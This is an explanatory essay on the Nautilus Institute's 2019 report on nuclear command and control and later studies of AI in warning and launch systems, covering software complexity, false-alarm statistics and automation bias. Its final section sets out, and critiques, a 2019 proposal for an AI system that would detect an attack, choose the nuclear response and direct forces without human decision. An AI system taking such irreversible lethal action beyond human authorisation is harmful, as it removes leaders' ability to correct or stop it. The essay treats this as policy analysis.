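# The Nautilus Institute's 2019 report on nuclear command and control, and its warnings about artificial intelligence

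## The 2019 report and the systems it studied

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. In January 2019 specialists met at Stanford University to compare how different countries do this, and in May the Nautilus Institute, a policy research organisation, published a summary of their discussion. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) covers topics including ageing hardware, cyber attack, the law of war, and who in each country may order a launch. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis.

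Artificial intelligence takes up a small part of the Synthesis Report. In the executive summary it shares one bullet point with hypersonic weapons, quantum computing and cyber capabilities. Workshop participants saw all of these as "simultaneously promising and problematic", able to make NC3 systems more stable in some respects while exposing them to new kinds of failure in others. The fullest discussion of AI is in a four-paragraph section on technology, which also covers quantum communications, 5G and hypersonic gliders. In their conclusions, Hayes and colleagues give hypersonic weapons, quantum computing and cyber challenges as examples of emerging technologies, but not AI, which is also missing from the seven research topics at the end. The warnings about AI are therefore part of a broader worry about putting complicated technology into nuclear command, and most of the detailed reasoning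 is in the specialist papers that came out afterwards.

### The workshop and its conveners

The meeting took place on 22 and 23 January 2019 at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. The Nautilus Institute, Stanford's Preventive Defense Project, and Technology for Global Security, a young Californian non-profit, convened it. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation paid for it. The same three organisers had already put their names to a report, published that month, on how social media storms might affect nuclear early warning.

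Technology for Global Security issued its own edition of the Synthesis Report, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019), dated a day after the Nautilus edition. Its title page lists four authors with their affiliations: Peter Hayes and Binoy Kampmark of Nautilus, Philip Reiner of Technology for Global Security, and Deborah Gordon of the Preventive Defense Project. Hayes explained in the opening talk why the meeting should look beyond the United States. Nautilus has continued to work on the subject, and Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) examines a US military instruction on missile warning.

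Reiner's organisation brought the interest in AI. A group of national security professionals and entrepreneurs had started it around 2016, and it became the Institute for Security and Technology in July 2020, as its *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020) announced. In September 2018 it ran a workshop with the Center for Global Security Research, part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) summarised in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. A joint report followed, *AI and the Military: Forever Altering Strategic Stability*, which Davis (2019) dates to 13 February 2019, three weeks after the Stanford meeting. *AI and the Military* covered broad questions that could be studied in nuclear command, among other areas: which AI techniques have near-term military uses, which of those matter for strategic stability, and whether AI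 could change the basic calculation behind deterrence.

Participants wrote 29 papers for the Stanford workshop, and the conveners began publishing them in May 2019. About a dozen profile national systems or parts of them. Others deal with law, insider threats, software engineering, cyber operations or the statistics of false alarms, and none of the 29 has artificial intelligence in its title.

The Synthesis Report gives inconsistent figures for how many experts took part and how many NC3 systems exist. The introduction mentions fifty NC3 experts, while an appendix describes a closed meeting of about thirty experts plus observers from relevant agencies. Perhaps the observers make up the difference. The report also counts fourteen NC3 systems in one place and fifteen in another, which Hayes's opening talk explains. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Five NATO members (Belgium, Germany, Italy,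 the Netherlands and Turkey) have a role in delivering American ones, which makes fourteen, and South Africa's dismantled system makes fifteen. The workshop covered ten of these systems.

### From a warning to an order

The American system is the best documented, so a warning is easiest to follow there. Suppose Russia launches a missile from a silo at a target in the United States, which it would reach in less than half an hour. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how the warning begins. Satellites in high orbit detect the rocket's infrared signal within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight.

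Early-warning software applies fixed rules to sensor data, identifies a launch and its trajectory, and passes the result to human operators for checking, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Russia seems to rely on the software more heavily. According to the workshop discussion reported by Hayes and colleagues, algorithms in Russia's warning system interpret the sensor data automatically, and the person monitoring them rarely needs to correct anything.

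Next, somebody has to judge whether the signal means an attack. American warning data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, where a system called Pathfinder merges feeds from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, the data were in separate systems and NORAD could not see them together. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder as an example of AI already in use. They also discuss tools that could recognise mobile launchers in satellite images, search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension, or use troop movements and supply lines to infer that an attack is coming. Many such tools depend on machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. But Pathfinder is the only working NC3 system that Mishra and Reiner name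 in this discussion, and much of what they write about the other tools describes the technology's general capabilities.

A warning that passes this assessment goes to the president, who alone can authorise a nuclear strike. In the workshop paper *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey (2019) recalls a nickname for the Cold War form of this decision, the "multiple choice test", in which the president picks which major attack option to execute. Hayes and colleagues note that senior officers who receive the order might disobey it at their own legal risk, but they have no veto. Decision-support software, which gathers, filters or ranks information and options for the human who decides, belongs at this stage. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, wants more of it. In a 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, STRATCOM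 promises AI that will "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing the president's decision.

The order then goes out as an Emergency Action Message. STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska can send it to missile silos, bombers and submarines, and command aircraft can send it if the ground sites are destroyed. Larsen (2019) explains in the workshop paper *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the message needs many channels because some radio frequencies are easy to jam, some fail in the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and only some can reach a submerged submarine. In this part of the chain, AI would most likely be used to predict which equipment is about to break. The crew that receives the message authenticates it and fires.

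Even the number of parts in this chain is uncertain. An American general counted 107 systems in 2017, Larsen says there are up to 160 depending on who is counting, and Cortino and Murphy refer to more than 250 components.

There is no public evidence that AI controls nuclear launches. The News (2026), covering the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes AI's role in nuclear command as probably limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. Outsiders cannot be more certain than that. SIPRI's (2026) survey of AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States had to rely on technical, media and industry reports, because the three governments have not made their positions clear. Based on what is known, AI is most likely to affect a launch decision by influencing the information the leader sees.

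### Always and never

NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands. Positive control means that the weapons work whenever a proper order arrives, even after an enemy has destroyed half the communications network. Negative control means that they never go off otherwise, whether by accident or because an officer acts alone. American practitioners call the pair the "always/never" requirement. Most measures that strengthen one kind of control weaken the other, since every extra lock or code is one more thing that can fail in a war.

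States strike the balance differently. South Africa gave priority to "never". No single government body could assemble a weapon, and the removal codes had to pass from the president through two ministers and then through the heads of the atomic energy corporation and the defence force. Pakistan has a harder problem because it relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's larger conventional forces, and it lacks early warning and real-time surveillance. Hayes and colleagues see its main difficulty as the tension between keeping control at the centre and giving authority to forces in the field before a crisis cuts them off. Early delegation makes it more likely that the weapons will work in a war, but also that someone will use one without permission.

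New software has to pass both tests. A program that detects an attack sooner helps with "always", but it threatens "never" if it reports an attack that is not happening (a false positive).

The tension is sharpest under a policy of launch under attack, which some writers call launch on warning. Under this policy, a country fires its nuclear weapons after detecting an incoming attack but before it lands. The missiles can then leave their silos before an enemy destroys them, but the leader has to decide on warning data alone, in the flight time left after detection and assessment, and early enough to get the order out. This is why speed is so valuable under the policy; a government willing to ride out a strike and answer the next day would gain little from a program that saves a minute. The Stanford participants expected a thorough rethink of what NC3 is for to lead to the "almost certain demotion"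 of this posture, except during a sustained crisis, though they did not explore the implications in depth.

### Why the timing mattered

The last major upgrade of American NC3 dated from the early 1980s. According to Larsen, the system was neglected for more than two decades after the Cold War, while the Air Force kept adding systems whenever it identified a new need. Each addition had a sound reason, but together they formed a "spaghetti bowl" that no rational analyst would have designed. In October 2018 the defense secretary made the head of STRATCOM, General John Hyten, the one person responsible for NC3, and in November Hyten asked for ideas on its next generation. When the Stanford workshop met in January 2019, the United States was already spending more than $5 billion a year on NC3 modernisation. Hayes told participants that the system was about to undergo "a total remake" that would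 include AI, quantum and cyber technologies.

China had a much simpler system and was building new technology into it early, without decades of old equipment to work around. Participants thought this might make China more eager to adopt AI and quantum computing before it clearly understood their weaknesses. Hayes and colleagues add that there was already evidence of China using these technologies to combine intelligence and improve remote sensing. They write that it was unclear whether Chinese planners had embraced full automation.

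The choices the workshop hoped to influence are still being worked through. Cortino and Murphy list replacements for nearly every part of the American system, some of them behind schedule, and the new airborne command post is not due until the mid to late 2030s. Official statements about AI have changed faster than the equipment. Mishra and Reiner point out that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. Seven years later, STRATCOM told Congress that it needed data scientists to help bring AI into the nuclear systems architecture.

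### How far the evidence goes

The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Unless a footnote gives a source, everything in the Synthesis Report rests on that discussion. When Hayes and colleagues write that "some argued" a point, a reader cannot tell whether the speakers had first-hand experience, such as commanding missile crews, or how many others agreed. The conveners and their rapporteur take sole responsibility for the text, so it does not commit the participants to its views. The specialist papers are easier to assess because each has a named author and most cite their sources.

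Secrecy limits both, because most people who study NC3 work outside the systems they describe. Hayes warned at the start that such scholars must be modest in their claims. The problem is worst for countries such as North Korea, whose command structure was compared to a black box in one discussion. It also affects the United States, where much of the information that would settle arguments about software in the warning chain is classified.

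The workshop also spent most of its time on command and control, and Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that it did not cover communications in depth. Individual papers such as Larsen's are better guides to how orders physically reach the forces.

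## Complex software and the problem of trusting machine learning

The workshop's doubts about AI grew out of an older worry about ordinary software. Modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital, which adds more code, and each new program exchanges data with existing ones. Ten programs form 45 pairs that might interact and a hundred form 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more. Nobody can test every combination. Eventually the people in charge no longer know how the whole system will behave, and Hayes and colleagues think this has already happened. They write that nuclear commanders are "currently unable to fully understand" how their existing systems work, let alone future ones, and that their adversaries are probably no better off.

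Participants repeatedly cited the slogan "complexity is the enemy of security". Hayes and colleagues support it with the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a designer can make software so simple that it plainly has no faults, or so complicated that nobody can see its faults. Hoare thought the simple kind was much harder to write. Some at the workshop accused the Pentagon of taking the easier route by using fashionable methods that get software into service quickly and cut out layers of testing. Others pointed out that the United States had done well with simple, conservative designs.

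The claim about commanders is the weakest step in the argument. Hayes and colleagues call it unavoidable but cite no study of what commanders know, and a person can often predict what a system will do without understanding every part of it. They do report that outsiders might be shocked by how little capacity exists to model the performance and failures of current NC3 systems. Without such models, it is hard to see how anyone could predict the effect of adding a new program.

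Machine learning adds another difficulty because no programmer wrote the rules it follows. The Synthesis Report describes it as mostly untested "in the wild", open to exploitation and unpredictable outside test conditions. Participants warned repeatedly of "abundant hyperbole" about AI's value, though one view was that AI, 5G and quantum computing would transform military affairs whatever happened in NC3.

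The remark about testing is out of date, because machine learning is now widely used in commercial products. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, counts commercial experience in an application's favour. But Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also cautions that this experience does not always carry over to military needs, and no commercial product has had to work during a nuclear attack.

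### The FAB-T terminals

The main example of complexity in the Synthesis Report is the Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T), which connect command posts and aircraft to protected military satellites for both nuclear and conventional operations. Participants thought that trying to give every function to every user through the same terminals was bound to cause trouble. Hayes and colleagues cite Pentagon reviewers who counted 1.3 million lines of code written between 2002 and 2010, and more than a hundred anomaly reports.

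The most worrying fault came to light later, in flight tests. According to *Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T)*, in the 2015 annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), some nuclear emergency action messages never arrived and others arrived with corrupted content. Some of the losses followed a ground terminal's switch from one satellite beam to another. Launch orders travel this way, so the fault threatened the "always" half of the always/never requirement. In the same year's assessment, DOT&E reported that the airborne terminal averaged 131.2 hours between critical failures, against a requirement of 665.

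FAB-T shows that complicated software is hard to get right. It is weaker evidence that nobody can understand such software, because testers did find the faults. It is less clear whether they found them in time. The Air Force extended its initial production order to all 84 planned terminals in February 2019, and STRATCOM began early use that June, a month after the Synthesis Report came out. According to DOT&E, testers found more deficiencies between June and December, and the manufacturer was still writing fixes.

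### Accidents in which nothing fails

Better engineering can fix a badly built terminal. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for nearly 40 years, is more concerned with accidents in which every part works. Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that the usual methods of safety analysis, which are 50 to 75 years old, cannot identify such accidents.

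Those methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. Engineers divide the system into components, estimate how reliable each one is and combine the estimates. If a system needs *n* components and each works with probability *r*, independently of the others, the whole works with probability *rⁿ*. A system that needs a hundred components, each 99.99% reliable, works about 99% of the time.

This calculation is valid only if the components operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do inside the system. There can be no feedback loops, and engineers must be able to study the interactions two at a time. Failures must also be random, but a program with a design flaw will repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions recur. Even when the calculation is valid, it gives only the probability that the components meet their specifications. Leveson points out that if those specifications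 are wrong for the situation, the system can be unsafe even when every component is 100% reliable.

Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, is the clearest case. When it unfolded its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced brief spurious signals from them, as expected. The engineers who wrote the onboard software had been told that such signals would mean the spacecraft had landed, so the program shut down the descent engines when it received them. The lander was still in the air, and it crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had missed the interaction between them. A second copy of the software, the standard remedy for unreliable components, would have shut the engines down too.

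Leveson also gives a military example. A Navy pilot, following instructions for a test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the aircraft fired a live missile instead.

To find such accidents in advance, Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the thing it controls, and accidents often happen when the model no longer matches reality. The lander's software modeled the spacecraft as being on the ground. Analysts using this method list the commands a system can give, work out when each would be dangerous, and look for ways the system could give it at that moment.

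The US Missile Defense Agency tried the method in 2005, shortly before it deployed its system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Leveson uses a fictional equivalent to describe the results, including two dangerous scenarios that required no broken component. The fictional system's fire-control computer prepares a launcher to fire if an operator has released the weapons and the computer is following at least one active track, an object its sensors have detected. Operators choose the rules by which old tracks expire. If they switch off all the rules, old tracks remain active, and a release command entered by mistake will prepare the launcher even when nothing is in the sky. The analysts also found a short interval in which a command intended for a routine test could reach a launcher connected to live interceptors.

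### Why Leveson would keep AI out

Leveson uses the nuclear warhead as a model of good practice. Its designers used simple mechanical devices to prevent accidental detonation through isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Leveson does not define these terms, but weapon engineers generally use them as follows. Isolation puts a barrier between the detonators and any stray electrical energy. Incompatibility means that only a distinctive signal can open the barrier, one that lightning or a short circuit would be extremely unlikely to imitate. Inoperability means that in a fire or crash, a part needed for detonation fails before the barrier does. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, but neither crash caused a nuclear detonation.

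An engineer can check each of these measures without knowing much about the rest of the weapon, which makes assurance possible. Assurance is justified confidence, based on design, analysis and testing, that a system will behave safely. Leveson accepts that it is sometimes possible for software too. The Space Shuttle's flight software had very few errors because NASA kept direct control of the work, wrote detailed requirements before any code and reviewed every change. Small computer memories also helped by limiting the number of features. FAB-T's 1.3 million lines of code are few compared with the more than 100 million that Leveson gives for a modern car.

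Leveson would allow only the most rigorous development methods for NC3, and concludes that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". She would also replace software with hardware wherever hardware gives more assurance. She says little about why AI in particular is unassurable, and none of the accidents in her paper involved machine learning. She mostly asserts that trustworthy AI is impossible now and for the foreseeable future, and adds that people want AI because it is "sexy" and they expect miracles from it.

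Lin gives more of the reasoning. An engineer can, at least in principle, follow a conventional program's steps from input to output. A trained model stores what it has learned in a vast number of numerical parameters, which people generally cannot turn back into rules they understand. Someone reviewing the lander's requirements could have found the line that equated leg signals with touchdown, but a trained model contains no such line. Testers can still try the model on many cases, though they cannot find the cases they forgot by reading it.

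One reply to this draws on Leveson's own theory. If safety belongs to the whole system, engineers might put an untrusted model behind a simple barrier that blocks its dangerous outputs, much as the warhead designers blocked stray electricity. A rule against shutting down the engines above a certain height would have saved the lander. I think this works where someone can specify the dangerous outputs in advance. It does not help much with judging whether an attack is under way, because no simple rule can detect when the model is wrong.

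### Cyber operations

The problems so far have come from honest mistakes. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist then at the University of Toronto, considers deliberate interference by an adversary. He accepts that digital technology can improve warning, communications and authentication, but argues that it also creates more complicated ways of failing and more places to attack.

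Some of the danger comes from confusion, because attackers make mistakes in systems they only partly understand, and leaders may decide badly when their information becomes unreliable during a crisis. Lindsay is more worried about miscalculation by leaders who are thinking clearly. Deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other can do, but a cyber operation works only while it stays secret. The attacker may believe it has weakened its opponent's forces, while the opponent still thinks they work and refuses to back down. Both then have reasons to take a risk they would avoid if they had the same information.

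Lindsay stresses that such operations are very difficult and that nuclear war by any of these routes is very unlikely. The argument applies to digital systems in general. Machine learning would extend it, because an adversary could also try to corrupt the data a model learns from.

### The case for some machine learning

Philip Reiner, who co-wrote the Synthesis Report, took a more favourable view of AI six months after it appeared. He and Alexa Wehsener, an analyst at Technology for Global Security, wrote *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener 2019) in answer to an article that called for an automated American system to respond to nuclear attack. Curtis McGiffin, who co-wrote that article, had also written a paper for the Stanford workshop. Reiner and Wehsener argued that NC3 already contained AI of various kinds, and that the useful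 questions were where to add more, how much and at what risk. They did not endorse the proposal for an automated response system.

They looked specifically at deep learning, the form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. They identified about 99 NC3 systems from public sources. After interviewing experts in AI and in NC3, they judged that about 39% of these systems could plausibly use deep learning, mainly for signal processing and for voice and data communications. They then estimated that deep learning might enter 93 or more systems in all, which is roughly 39% of 240, the highest count they cite. That assumes the systems they could not identify resemble the ones they could. "Plausible" is also a weak standard, because it rests on expert opinion, and no designer had told them of any intention to use deep learning in these systems.

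Reiner and Wehsener expected benefits such as faster data processing, better detection of unusual activity and fewer errors in warning. They acknowledged unknowns, including how errors would build up when one deep learning system passes information to another. If ten systems in a row each make an error 1% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one has made an error is almost 10%. Leveson distrusts this kind of calculation. Systems trained on similar data may fail together, or one may react badly to another's normal output, and the 10% would then be a poor estimate of the risk.

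### Critical and supporting functions

Separating critical functions from supporting ones seems to make the two positions easier to reconcile. Leveson objects that nobody can justify enough confidence in AI, but a tool that predicts when a pump will wear out requires much less confidence than one that interprets a missile warning. Reiner and Wehsener wanted to keep deep learning well away from launch decisions.

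Lin offers six tests for telling safer uses from riskier ones. An application carries less risk if its mistakes do little harm, if industry is developing something similar, if people have time to review its output, if they can check that output against known facts, if the rest of the system can run without the application, and if an independent mechanism can limit the damage when it fails. Predictive maintenance does well on most of these tests, while recommending a course of action in a crisis does badly.

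But most of the candidates that Reiner and Wehsener name are not maintenance tools. They include systems in submarine radio rooms and a receiver terminal, the sort of equipment that carries orders to the forces. Engineers could check deep learning there by comparing the message sent with the message received, and commercial work on signal processing would help. Still, the stakes are very high, and a crew waiting for an order has no time to review the output. FAB-T lost messages even without AI. Reiner and Wehsener therefore do disagree with Leveson about communications.

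*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study written for the Federation of American Scientists, reaches a similar view of communications. Its author is the space policy specialist Peter Hays, not Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute. The study rates uses of AI in predictive maintenance, equipment monitoring and training simulators as low risk. It rates automatic rerouting of communications as medium risk, because this might cut key decision-makers out of the chain and accidentally hand their authority to others. It rates launching weapons without human authorisation as high risk, along with launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque models.

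Even a maintenance tool is safe only if it stays separate from critical systems. The test command that could reach live interceptors came from a supporting activity, and it was dangerous because of a connection the designers had overlooked. Lin's test of whether the rest of the system can run without the AI partly checks for this separation. Engineers would also have to show that the AI's output cannot reach anything critical, which is the kind of analysis Leveson recommends.

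### What the United States now plans

The United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3, according to Hays. Congress stated in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision.

The new hardware programmes will allow for more AI regardless. A new satellite system for strategic communications, due to take over by the 2030s, has a modular design so that machine learning can be added later. For missile warning, the Pentagon is moving from a few large satellites to many smaller ones in several orbits, with new ground software to combine their data. This makes the network harder to destroy, but warning could then draw on a mixture of military and commercial sensors of uneven quality, and somebody will have to decide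 how much to trust each one.

Certification is the main gap. The older warning and communications satellites went through a formal process meant to ensure they would perform exactly as designed, even under attack. That process suits a closed system that changes slowly. Hays warns that the Pentagon is deploying distributed networks faster than it can decide how to certify them, and that some may contribute to NC3 without certification. Machine learning makes this harder because a model can change each time its developers retrain it, so approval of the old version may provide little assurance about the new one.

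No existing body is responsible for certifying AI for NC3. Hays proposes a national authority that would set standards, oversee independent tests and require recertification whenever a model or its operating environment changed materially. The proposal does not specify what evidence the authority should accept. Hays wants models whose reasoning commanders can follow, but concedes that following it may become harder as AI grows more capable.

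Hays also suggests building several independent AI systems, with one in daily use and two kept isolated to check it during an alert. Disagreement between them would be a useful warning, but if all three had learned from similar data, they could agree because they shared the same mistake.

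## False warnings, decision time and human judgment

Participants at the Stanford workshop were shown a False Positives Calculator during a discussion of Bayesian statistics. Hayes and colleagues link it to Sam Savage, a writer on the statistics of risk who contributed the workshop paper on false alarms. They note that people tend to underestimate how likely an alarm is to be false, but they give no figures. The numbers below are an illustration and do not describe any real warning system.

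Suppose the chance that an attack is under way during any one watch is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 watches without an attack. In 10 million watches, there would be about 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, would be real, even though the system detects 99% of attacks.

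Bayes' rule generalises this calculation. If *p* is the chance of attack before the alarm (the prior), *d* the share of attacks the system detects and *f* its false alarm rate, then the chance that an alarm is real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
| --- | --- |
| Calm period, one detector | 1% |
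| Crisis with a prior of 1 in 100, one detector | 91% |
| Calm period, one detector with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| Calm period, two independent detectors both raise the alarm | 91% |
| Calm period, second detector repeats all the first one's errors | 1% |
| Calm period, second detector repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 9% |

The crisis example keeps the same equipment and alarm and changes only the prior. But nobody can measure that prior. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on the American warning system, treats such probabilities as degrees of belief. If leaders believe the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 1,000, then after an alarm they will put the chance at 91% when it is really about 50%.

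### What AI would add to a warning

A second independent detector helps so much because both detectors would give a false alarm in the same watch only once in a million watches. Even a small overlap in their errors removes most of this benefit. The independence of an AI added to early warning therefore matters at least as much as its accuracy. A machine-learning program that reanalyzes satellite data cannot confirm the satellite's warning, because a fault in the satellite will affect both the warning and the program's analysis.

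Programs that merge several sources could even remove a safeguard. Commanders who see only a combined threat score cannot tell whether the satellite and the radar agreed or whether a strong signal from one outweighed the absence of a signal from the other. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% would not help with false alarms either, because the chance that an alarm in a calm period is real would stay at about 1%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would be a real improvement, but ten out of eleven alarms in a calm period would still be false.

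The 2011 US STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed already calls for confirmation by two kinds of detector, infrared satellites and radar. Because they work on different physical principles, solar glare that interferes with an infrared sensor should not affect a radar. But the strategic system, which warns national leaders, shares satellites and a ground station with the theatre system, which warns forces in the field. One data fault could therefore produce two reports that seem to confirm each other.

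The theatre system also tolerates more false reports in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. Its operators normally have to take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis or war the site commander can drop the second. These rules come from an instruction that may since have changed. According to the instruction, no adjustment can eliminate anomalous reports. Experience supports this. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, counts six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980.

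### Automation in Russia and early warning in China

Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, explains why the person monitoring Russia's warning algorithms has such a small role. Soviet designers planned a visual channel for their warning satellites so that an operator could help evaluate what the sensors detected, but they later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and kept testing it, while operators had less training and might be affected by their emotions. The system now changes the threat level automatically. The operator reports the warning through a separate channel and can argue that it is a mistake and should go no further.

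Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet Air Force, does not think the algorithms can foresee everything. Natural events, unfamiliar foreign missiles and deliberate provocations can all mislead them, and the sun's behaviour caused difficulties for some time. Nothing in this account depends on machine learning, so conventional software can also leave people with only a minor role in the process.

An operator's right to object is useful only if the operator has grounds for objecting. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, had such grounds. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) recounts that when the warning system showed five incoming missiles, Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He was drawing on knowledge of strategy, which the satellite data did not contain.

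Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, found that Chinese strategists worried more about a false negative, in which a surprise attack destroys their missiles before anyone detects it, than about a false positive. They seemed less concerned about false positives than the Americans or Russians, and had less experience of them. Their priorities made sense for a country with a small arsenal and weak early warning. China also stored its warheads separately from its missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack, so a false alarm was less likely to lead straight to a launch.

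Kania saw signs that this might change. A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science described launching a counterattack once China had reliably established that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles, and treated this as consistent with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A 2015 text from its National Defense University called for missile units to stay on high alert. Kania thought these passages pointed towards launch on warning but could not confirm that it had become policy. If China adopted it, false positives would become much more dangerous, because China might act on one without waiting for a warhead to land.

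AI could have either effect here. By combining data from many sensors, it might give Chinese leaders a clearer picture and more confidence that they would notice an attack. In the crisis example, if a system detects 99% of attacks, the absence of an alarm could calm leaders because it lowers the chance of attack from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. If the system detects only half of attacks, the chance falls to about 1 in 200. Hayes and colleagues raise a similar concern about North Korea, which has no long-range warning system to reassure its leaders that an attack is not under way.

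But Kania also warned that AI might produce more false positives, because adversaries can corrupt its data and developers have few relevant examples to train it on. In 2019 there was no clear evidence that China had put AI into its nuclear command system. Much of her argument relies on military research and official writings, which are better evidence of what interested the Chinese armed forces than of what they had deployed.

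### Speed and automation bias

Hayes and colleagues contrast the "multiple choice" test with an essay test that allows time to think. They hoped technical measures could give leaders that time. Faster analysis might do so, but only if the leader gets the minutes it saves. Planners could instead use those minutes to launch sooner, and an adversary could eliminate them by moving its missiles closer.

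Some of the pressure on leaders comes from the prepared options. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). One pointed out that leaders may not know how to adapt these options, which leaves them with a few choices that an adversary might predict. Another worried that a president who received a detailed, polished briefing might assume that experienced staff had weighed its contents, when a language model had written it in seconds.

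Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this worse. Field describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, then told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had been none. The false memory may be the more worrying result for nuclear warning, because an officer who wrongly remembers that a second sensor confirmed an alarm loses the protection that sensor could give against trusting the first too much.

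The study involved pilots, not missile-warning crews, who train specifically to question alarms. People are also poor judges of false positives when they work without machines, as the workshop's calculator was meant to show. A simple program that displayed the chance of a real attack under several priors might improve a leader's judgment, but it would have to make clear that the priors were guesses.

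### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther, an American deterrence specialist, and Curtis McGiffin, one of the workshop's authors, published the proposal that Reiner and Wehsener later answered. According to Field, they argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI were leaving American leaders too little time to respond to an attack. They preferred an AI-based system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces.

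They also listed alternatives to automation. The United States could strengthen its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, declare itself willing to strike first on warning of an enemy's preparations, or place nuclear weapons near its adversaries' borders to push them into arms control talks. They argued for automation on the grounds that deterrence depends on an enemy believing it cannot prevent retaliation. That belief might weaken if an attack could kill the president or cut communications before an order went out.

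The name "Dead Hand" comes from a Soviet system, officially called Perimeter, which entered service in 1986. If the normal command links fail, Perimeter launches rockets that broadcast the firing order in flight to the surviving nuclear forces. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that Perimeter's central component runs on AI software.

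Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped to design the nuclear command system, gave a more detailed account in a 2003 book, which a reader quotes in a comment on Ryabikhin's paper. Yarynich wrote that a crew in a hardened bunker sends the order only if the leadership has given preliminary authorisation, the crew has lost all contact with the leaders, and several types of sensor have detected nuclear explosions. Field similarly describes three officers in a bunker launching the rockets. Because Yarynich worked on the system himself, his account is better evidence than the rumour about AI.

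If Yarynich is right, the American proposal went further than the Soviet system, because the machine would choose the response itself and could do so while the missiles were still in the air. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, which are far harder to mistake than a warning sensor's signal. In the calm-period example, a machine that fired whenever one detector raised an alarm would be wrong 99% of the times it fired. Its designers could require independent confirmation or a higher threshold, but that would use up some of the time they wanted to save.

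Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave Field several objections. One was automation bias, because the next Petrov might defer to the machine, or there might be "no Petrov" at all. Another was that no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so developers would have to train the system entirely on simulated attacks. However, warning satellites detect real missiles all the time, and Hayes gives a typical figure of six to 20 in a quiet shift at one American base. Developers could use these to teach a program what a launch looks like, but they still have no real example of the event that matters most, a large nuclear attack on the United States, possibly combined with jamming and sabotage.

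Horowitz also thought the system unnecessary, because the United States can retaliate even after a surprise attack. Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but automatic retaliation would not stop the incoming warheads either. It could help only by deterring the attack, and submarines that would survive a first strike already provide much of that deterrence. The better argument for automation is that the people who give the orders might be killed, but judging by Perimeter, a government can address this risk by delegating authority to a protected crew.

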